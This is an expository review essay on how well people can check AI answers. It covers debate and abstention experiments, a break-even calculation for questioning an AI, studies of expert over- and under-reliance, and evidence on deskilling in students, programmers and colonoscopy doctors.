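The best-known result with this arrangement comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). People chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate.

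These judges had more to go on than the arguments, because software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. The researchers told judges to trust only those quotations, so a debater could quote selectively but couldn't invent a passage without the judge finding out. The judges had also been through training, after which the researchers kept 21 of the original 30.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people often have firm opinions. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, especially if they started with mainstream views. Among mainstream judges who began and ended with a wrong answer, the single adviser raised confidence about twice as much as the debate did.

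In the latest experiment, from October 2026, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as early supersonic airliners. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate without marked quotations, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

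The debate clearly improved people's accuracy, but they had started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing. Combining the votes of several judges brought accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight. Letting judges discuss the question afterwards didn't improve accuracy further.

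Differences in topics, judges and debaters could explain some of the gap between 88% and 58%. Still, a judge who can't check anything outside the debate can only compare one argument with another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites evidence that debate and similar methods succeed less often as the supervised AI gets stronger.

The judge of a debate needs some knowledge of the subject to follow both arguments. Someone also has to choose the two answers being debated. A debate over which of two cough syrups to take could be honest and well argued on both sides without anyone mentioning blood-pressure tablets.

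### Assistants that decline to answer

An assistant that doesn't answer when it is likely to be wrong leaves novices with fewer wrong answers to catch, but it doesn't help anyone test an answer.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* describes how people responded to such an assistant. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing the AI's advice. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the earlier decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two.

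On those last two decisions, people who rated their own financial skills highly switched to the AI's recommendation 53.3% of the time if it had sometimes declined to advise and 38.2% if it had always advised. For everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual skill at the decisions didn't predict their response. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort with the assistant that sometimes declined. Constant advice seems to have tired them, and they gradually took less of it.

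The experiment can't show whether declining helps people avoid errors, because all of the advice was sound and the AI declined at random. It does suggest that declining has a different effect on people who think they know the subject. If novices listen less to an assistant that sometimes declines, they would lose some of the benefit of its better answers.

Users can tell when an assistant declines to answer, even if they don't know the subject. But they also need evidence that it tends to decline when it would have been wrong, and somewhere else to take the question.

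### A fact on the screen or in memory

Researchers could test directly whether on-screen help can replace knowledge. They would collect a few hundred answers from a current assistant, including its real mistakes, and find the fact that exposes each mistake. They would then randomly assign participants to five groups. A week before seeing the answers, the first group would learn these facts mixed in with many others, so that none stood out. The second group would see the relevant fact next to each answer, the third would see background information the assistant selected, the fourth would get links, and the fifth would get only the answers.

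If people who saw the fact rejected as many wrong answers as people who had learned it, and kept as many right ones, then showing people a fact would be a good substitute for their remembering it. If the learners did better, that would support the argument about expectation and surprise. The third group, which saw background chosen by the assistant, matters most in practice. If that background helped much less than the background chosen by the researchers, most of the benefit would depend on having someone who already knew the answer choose what to show.

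Some of the mistakes should be omissions, which links and quoted passages would probably do least to reveal.

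## Does questioning help when the AI is more accurate than the user?

People who question an AI's answers catch some errors but also reject some correct answers. As the AI gets more accurate, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake. Beyond some level of accuracy, a person who questions every answer will do worse than one who accepts them all.

### The break-even point

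That level depends on how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones. Let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, d the share of its wrong answers that the user rejects, and f the share of its right answers that the user rejects. The user judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so

share of correct judgments = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Someone who accepts everything judges correctly a of the time. Compared with that, questioning gains (1 − a)d and loses af, so it pays only if

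d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, questioning helps only if the user rejects wrong answers more than four times as often as right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the user must reject wrong answers more than 19 times as often. In general, questioning helps as long as the AI's accuracy is below d ÷ (d + f), where d is the share of wrong answers the user rejects and f is the share of right answers the user rejects.

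In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people who saw the background fact they needed rejected 53% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. At those rates, questioning improves accuracy if the AI is right less than about 82% of the time (0.53 ÷ 0.65). People without the background rejected 39% and 11%, which puts the threshold at about 78%. The AI in the experiment was right only 70% of the time, so both groups gained by questioning it. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the group with the background would score 84.5%, 5.5 points lower than if they accepted every answer.

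These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting an error costs k times as much as rejecting a right answer. Questioning then pays if

k > af ÷ ((1 − a)d)

For people with the relevant background, questioning an AI that is right 90% of the time makes sense only if following its wrong advice would do more than about twice as much harm as ignoring its good advice. This ratio, k, has to exceed about 4 when the AI is right 95% of the time, and about 22 when it is right 99% of the time.

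The calculation assumes that d and f stay the same as the AI improves, but they may not. People notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, so d could fall. But f could also fall as people learn that the AI is usually right. Whether questioning still helps depends on how fast the ratio of d to f rises.

The calculation also assumes there are only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. If there are more, a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, so d should count only the errors that the user corrects, which makes questioning look worse.

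### When following the AI scores higher

In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which fits the two-answer assumption. The AI was right 80% of the time. When people saw only its verdict, untrained participants rejected 24.5% of its wrong verdicts and 13.4% of its right ones, while trained tutors rejected 34.0% and 20.6%.

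The untrained participants therefore over-relied more, yet they scored higher overall, at 74.2% compared with 70.3%. That gap may be due to chance, but a similar one was statistically significant when the AI also highlighted the words its verdict was based on (76.2% compared with 70.7%). Neither group reached 80% with any version of the AI. People also took longer when they were given explanations, which did not clearly improve their accuracy.

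Both groups rejected wrong verdicts a little less than twice as often as right ones. The tutors disagreed more often but were no better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. On these figures, their extra disagreement would have helped only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time. But the tutors were 22 years old on average and did no better than the other group without AI, so the experiment is weak evidence about real experts.

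Doctors also gained less from an accurate assistant than they could have. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors who work in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts in the paper imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time.

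Chanda and colleagues report that doctors who were wrong at first adopted the assistant's right answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right at first resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time. These rates overstate how well doctors handled the assistant's errors, because they leave out 44 decisions in which the doctor's first answer and the assistant's answer were both wrong, and the doctors corrected none of these. Across all decisions, doctors ended up with the right answer about 34% of the time when the assistant was wrong, and with a wrong answer about 10% of the time when it was right.

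| People | AI's accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Questioning pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, with background | 70% | 53% | 12% | 82% |
| Goyal and colleagues, without background | 70% | 39% | 11% | 78% |
| Chanda and colleagues, doctors | 87.5% | 34% | 10% | 76% |
| Chen and colleagues, untrained people | 80% | 25% | 13% | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | 80% | 34% | 21% | 62% |
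| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 75% | 39% | 28% | 58% |

Only Goyal and colleagues used an AI whose accuracy was below the break-even point. In the other experiments, people would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Lay people and doctors in the skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues also scored lower than the AI alone.

It is hard to reject more errors without also rejecting more right answers. Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues adopted 76.9% of the assistant's right answers when they thought a source supported them, compared with 34.0% when they didn't. But they resisted only 34.8% of its wrong answers when they thought a source supported them, compared with 92.0% when they didn't. Part of these differences may arise because people who already find an answer convincing read its sources more generously.

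### Experts who discount good advice

Radiologists may not benefit from an AI's help even when the AI is more accurate than most of them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five senior radiologists. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but on average the AI's estimates did not.

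The AI's estimates made the radiologists more accurate when its confidence was very high and less accurate when its confidence was low. Agarwal and colleagues found that this happened because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a user less accurate, because even a small move towards good evidence is an improvement. But users can become less accurate if they treat the AI's estimate as independent when it rests on the same evidence as their own, because they count that evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 50% to 60%, and the AI also says 60% because of the same shadow. She should stay at 60%, but if she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she will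 go up to about 69%.

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with AI help if radiologists could learn to combine their own judgment with the AI's predictions properly.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports from earlier research that professional forecasters rely on advice from algorithms less than lay people do, which lowers their accuracy. It also reports that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. The paper attributes such under-reliance mainly to people's sense of their own expertise. If so, teaching people a little about a subject could make them worse at using a good assistant by raising their confidence faster than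 their skill.

Some experts know when to overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A rule against overriding would therefore improve most of these judges' decisions but make those of the skilled few worse.

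Experts may also disagree with an AI less over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists whose hospital system had introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started to defer to the AI. It is unclear which explanation is right, because nobody checked every scan independently. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, and experience did not clearly explain the difference.

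### Do people and AI do better together?

The largest summary of the evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that uses AI agents to find, read and combine the results of experiments on people working with generative AI. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

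The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises that earlier work as finding that collaboration helped more when the person started out better than the AI, and that human involvement often made results worse when the AI was already better. This matches the break-even calculation.

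The comparison with "the better of the two" is strict, because researchers can pick the winner afterwards, while users often don't know in advance whether they or the AI will do better on a task. Results also varied widely, and without the outlying experiments the shortfall was only 0.20. The researchers checked only a sample of 30 at each stage, so the AI agents may have misread some papers. Even so, the evidence is strong that people with AI usually beat people alone, and fairly strong that they often fall short of a good AI.

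*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a trial with 50 doctors, published in 2024, in which doctors with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it still scored well below the model alone.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because the paper measures "synergy" against the person alone. People gained even on problems that the AI couldn't solve by itself. The break-even calculation leaves out such gains because it covers only accepting or rejecting an answer. In a conversation, the user can also correct a misunderstanding or suggest another approach.

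People can also help by advising the AI instead of deciding themselves. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), an AI model became more accurate with radiologists' support, and its confidence better matched its accuracy.

Many of these experiments may also have given people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better results for people and AI together, though the evidence is tentative.

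### Choosing which answers to question

An AI's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI gave good advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did worse in complex cases. Doctors often did poorly in those cases too, so people won't necessarily do better where an AI is weak.

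Users can be more accurate than an AI on some cases even when they are no better on average. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting collapsed lung tissue on X-rays. The radiologists were no better on average, but they outperformed every algorithm on a large group of patients.

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the hardest tenth of questions. If people reject answers at the rates Goyal and colleagues found for users given background information, questioning every answer would lower accuracy from 95% to about 86%. Questioning only the answers to the hardest tenth, at the same rejection rates, would raise it to about 96%.

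As with common and rare conditions, it is hard to tell which group a question belongs to, and doing so often takes subject knowledge. Sorting questions this way is a more modest use of that knowledge than checking every answer, and perhaps a more useful one.

### Reasons to question a better adviser

A user can question an answer without overruling it. If an error would cost £1,000 and the assistant is right 95% of the time, a fully reliable check is worth up to £50 (0.05 × £1,000). The woman with the cough can call her pharmacist for free. She would then rely on the pharmacist's judgment instead of her own, so she needn't worry much about rejecting a correct answer.

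The consequences of a mistake can also favour accepting the AI's advice. If an assistant tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital, wrongly rejecting the advice could kill them, while wrongly accepting it would waste an evening. If it tells them to stay at home, wrongly accepting is the more dangerous mistake. Users should therefore question reassuring answers more than alarming ones, even if the assistant is equally accurate in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues use the same idea in their model, in which a radiologist's decision depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm.

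Questioning can also help because one assistant could give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while a hundred human advisers would usually make different mistakes. At the rates Goyal and colleagues found with background, about 53 of 100 users would reject a wrong answer and about 12 would reject a right one. A developer who counted the rejections could easily tell which answers to check again, even if each user would have done better to accept everything.

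Users can provide this benefit by reporting a doubt, whether or not they act on it. The benefit is therefore a good argument for a button labeled "I think this is wrong", but a weaker one for following one's own judgment. Users would also fail to report errors that nearly everyone believes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that people and AI may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions.

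The most convincing reply is that only users know their own circumstances and aims. Clinical history helped the radiologists because the AI didn't have it. Participants in the skin-diagnosis experiments, like the AI, didn't know the patient's age or history, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. The woman whose mole had grown knew something the system didn't, so its published accuracy was a poor guide to her case.

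Usually, though, the user should tell the assistant the missing fact and ask again before overruling it. The user's aims are different, because the assistant's accuracy doesn't settle them. An assistant may be right that a drug would give a patient three more months on average, and the patient may still refuse it because of the nausea. Even on the preemption view, an authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons only on subjects the authority knows better, which don't include what the person wants from life.

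### Measuring rejections as AI improves

Part of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues measured how the AI performed alone. If researchers always measured this and reported how often people rejected right and wrong answers, readers could calculate the break-even point.

Researchers would then need to learn how it changes as the AI improves. They could take real answers from a current assistant and sort the questions into sets on which it was right 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of the time. They would randomly assign people with different levels of subject knowledge to one set each. To do better than accepting everything, people would have to reject wrong answers at more than 4, 9, 19 and 99 times the rate at which they reject right ones, respectively. With 500 people per set and 100 questions per person,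 even participants given the 99% set would see about 500 errors in total.

Half of the people in each set would question any answer they liked. The others would question only answers that were reassuring, concerned unusual cases, or ignored something they knew about their own situation. Some questions would therefore have to include private facts that people could choose to share with the assistant. The researchers would also decide how much each kind of mistake counts before they began, because otherwise they could choose k afterwards to make either group look better.

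## Does using AI weaken the knowledge needed to check it?

People who leave work to an AI assistant get less practice at that work, and may become worse at noticing when the assistant gets it wrong. Lange shares this worry about the loss of human expertise. The claim that beginners who use AI never learn a skill needs different evidence from the claim that experts who use AI lose a skill they already have. The evidence about beginners is considerably stronger.

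### Practising with a chatbot

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, and others also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third group had a tutoring version of GPT-4, which had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

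| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot row shows the average for books and notes plus that chatbot's estimated effect. Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but then scored about five points (17%) lower in the exam than they would have without it. The tutoring version prevented this drop, but students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook.

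The ordinary chatbot answered these problems correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students wrong methods. To check this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems where it often made mistakes with problems where it rarely did. Its logical errors greatly lowered practice scores but did not clearly add to the loss in the exam. The more likely cause of that loss is that students copied answers instead of working them out. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, but students who copied from it would still get little practice.

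The students didn't notice the effect. Those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

### Learning to find errors

The Turkish exam tested whether students could solve problems, which is not quite the same as checking an AI's solutions. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer to testing the ability to check. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

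In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), programmers who had used AI for a coding task scored 50% on a quiz that asked them to explain concepts, read code and find errors in it. Those who had worked without AI scored 67%. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference may be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check code written by an AI. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the quiz did not use real mistakes made by an assistant.

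Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people using the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
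| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn, as long as they use it to understand the work. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of participants to ask for explanations.

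The quiz followed within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. It also didn't test the tools that now write most code, carrying out whole tasks with little input. Anthropic, which makes one of these tools, expects them to harm learning more than the chat assistant did.

### Do weaker students lose more?

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes Prather and colleagues' 2024 study of beginners learning to program with AI. Stronger beginners could ignore the AI's poor suggestions, but these could lead struggling students further off course. Some of the struggling students also thought they understood more than they did. In *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026), the top students tended to explore a problem and try to make sense of it with the AI, unlike the weakest students. The paper suggests that these habits may reinforce the differences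 between the two groups.

If so, people who already know little would gain the least knowledge from using an assistant. But the stronger students may have had better habits to begin with. In the Turkish experiment, both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores during practice, and neither clearly changed it in the exam. A widening gap between stronger and weaker students is plausible, though the larger experiment did not find one.

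### Can AI tutoring build knowledge?

An assistant can also teach people what they need to know to check it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. People improved about as much with ChatGPT's help as with human tutors' written help.

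This result is more encouraging than the one from Turkey, perhaps because the comparison was easier to beat. The Turkish students without AI had a textbook, their notes and a lesson they had just heard. The Turkish study also tested only "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", co-author Alp Sungu told Dolan (2026) in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The researchers think a more active tutor could produce real gains.

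Averages across studies are less helpful than they look. Mahmoud describes a meta-analysis by Boolzen and colleagues of AI in science and mathematics teaching, which found a positive effect on average. But journals tend to publish successes more than failures, and once the researchers corrected for this, the evidence favoured no overall effect. Individual results ranged from harm to benefit. Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that effects did not clearly depend on which version of a model students used or for how long, so students don't seem to learn more just because a model is more capable.

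How the tool responds when a user asks for the answer probably matters more. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning. Its designers barred it from giving answers and had it ask about strategy instead. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review from a company that sells AI tools, warns that over-dependence on chatbots can impair memory, which fits Oakley and colleagues' account of learning. Outside such programmes, people can choose an ordinary assistant over a tutor, and FutureEd cites Anthropic's finding that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

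A trial lasting a school year could show whether a tutoring assistant preserves students' ability to check AI answers. Researchers would randomly assign classes to practise with books, an ordinary AI assistant or a tutoring assistant. A month after the last lesson, students would solve problems alone and judge a current model's real answers, some of them wrong. If the classes with the tutoring assistant rejected as many wrong answers as the classes with books, without rejecting more right ones, AI use would not have to weaken the ability to check. Keeping the classes with books from using AI would be difficult, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

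### Do experts lose their skill?

The worry about experts is based largely on a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors usually measure their own performance by the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. To check the AI, they must be able to find adenomas themselves, because otherwise they won't notice the ones it misses.

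Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

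A comparison like this can't show by itself that AI caused the fall, because other things, such as the mix of patients, changed at the same time. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients at a clinic dropped from 60% to 40%, its detection rate would fall from about 27% to 23%, even if every doctor was as good as before.

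The real shift in age was small, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have found fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

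The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier, though the difference may be due to chance. If it is not, either the doctors' own detection had declined by more than the AI improved it, or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find. A comparison with clinics that had not yet introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations, because AI could not have caused a similar fall there.

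Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. A doctor used to a system that marks growths may look less carefully when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse in attention would still harm patients, but it should be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

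### Longer studies of the same doctors

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

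| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, because some doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible results narrowly excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish one. But AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

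Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline was temporary, since they were still using AI on other days. A Japanese study makes this less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors presumably kept switching between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did. Their detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so three years of ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

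*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study. Using AI may weaken experts' skills, but this is far from established, since the two longer studies found no loss.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials. Clinics could introduce AI on randomly chosen dates, so that those still waiting could be compared with those already using it. The doctors would also watch recorded examinations containing growths the AI had missed, before they had AI, while using it and again one month after it was removed. If they missed more growths while using AI, the cause would be inattention if they later recovered and lost skill if they did not.

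### Which skills can people let go?

People have let many skills go when tools took over the work, and often lost little by it. As Shen and Tamkin note, accounting software freed people from raw calculation to look for better tax strategies. Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting if the tool is good enough and nearly always available. Suppose that AI raises detection by g points when it is on, and that regular use lowers detection by l points when it is off. Patients as a whole then benefit if the share of examinations with AI is greater than

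l ÷ (g + l)

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If doctors lose 6 points when working without AI, as in Poland, AI would have to be used in more than 43% of examinations for detection to rise overall. But they suspect that the doctors working without AI in such trials had already lost some skill. If those doctors had lost the full 6 points, AI's true gain would be only 2.1 points, and it would have to be used in more than 74% of examinations. A hospital that always uses AI could accept the loss in either case. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 American examinations, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill.

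That calculation leaves out days when the system fails. Bastani and colleagues mention that the American aviation regulator advised pilots to rely less on autopilot so they could still fly safely without it.

Skills also differ in how much they matter for checking. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions off their quiz because anyone can fix a mistake in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, with a quick search. Such a mistake is also easy to notice, because it often stops the program from running. But a program built on a misunderstood concept may run and still give wrong results, and only someone who understands the concept will notice. People can more safely lose a skill when the errors it would catch are obvious without it.

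It is less clear whether people can learn to check work they have never done. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) offers some hope. Developers could understand AI-written code that followed a familiar convention, even though they hadn't written it. Skill at working with AI also seemed separate from general engineering experience, so people may be able to learn it directly. But knowing the convention helps only if the code follows it, which someone still has to check.

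Today's experts mostly learned their work before they had AI, so even firm proof that they keep their skill would not show that the next generation will acquire it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI first to trainees and early-career doctors, because the less experienced doctors found more growths with it. But those doctors had all done at least 100 examinations before the trial began, so the trial can't show how AI would affect a doctor who used it from the first examination.
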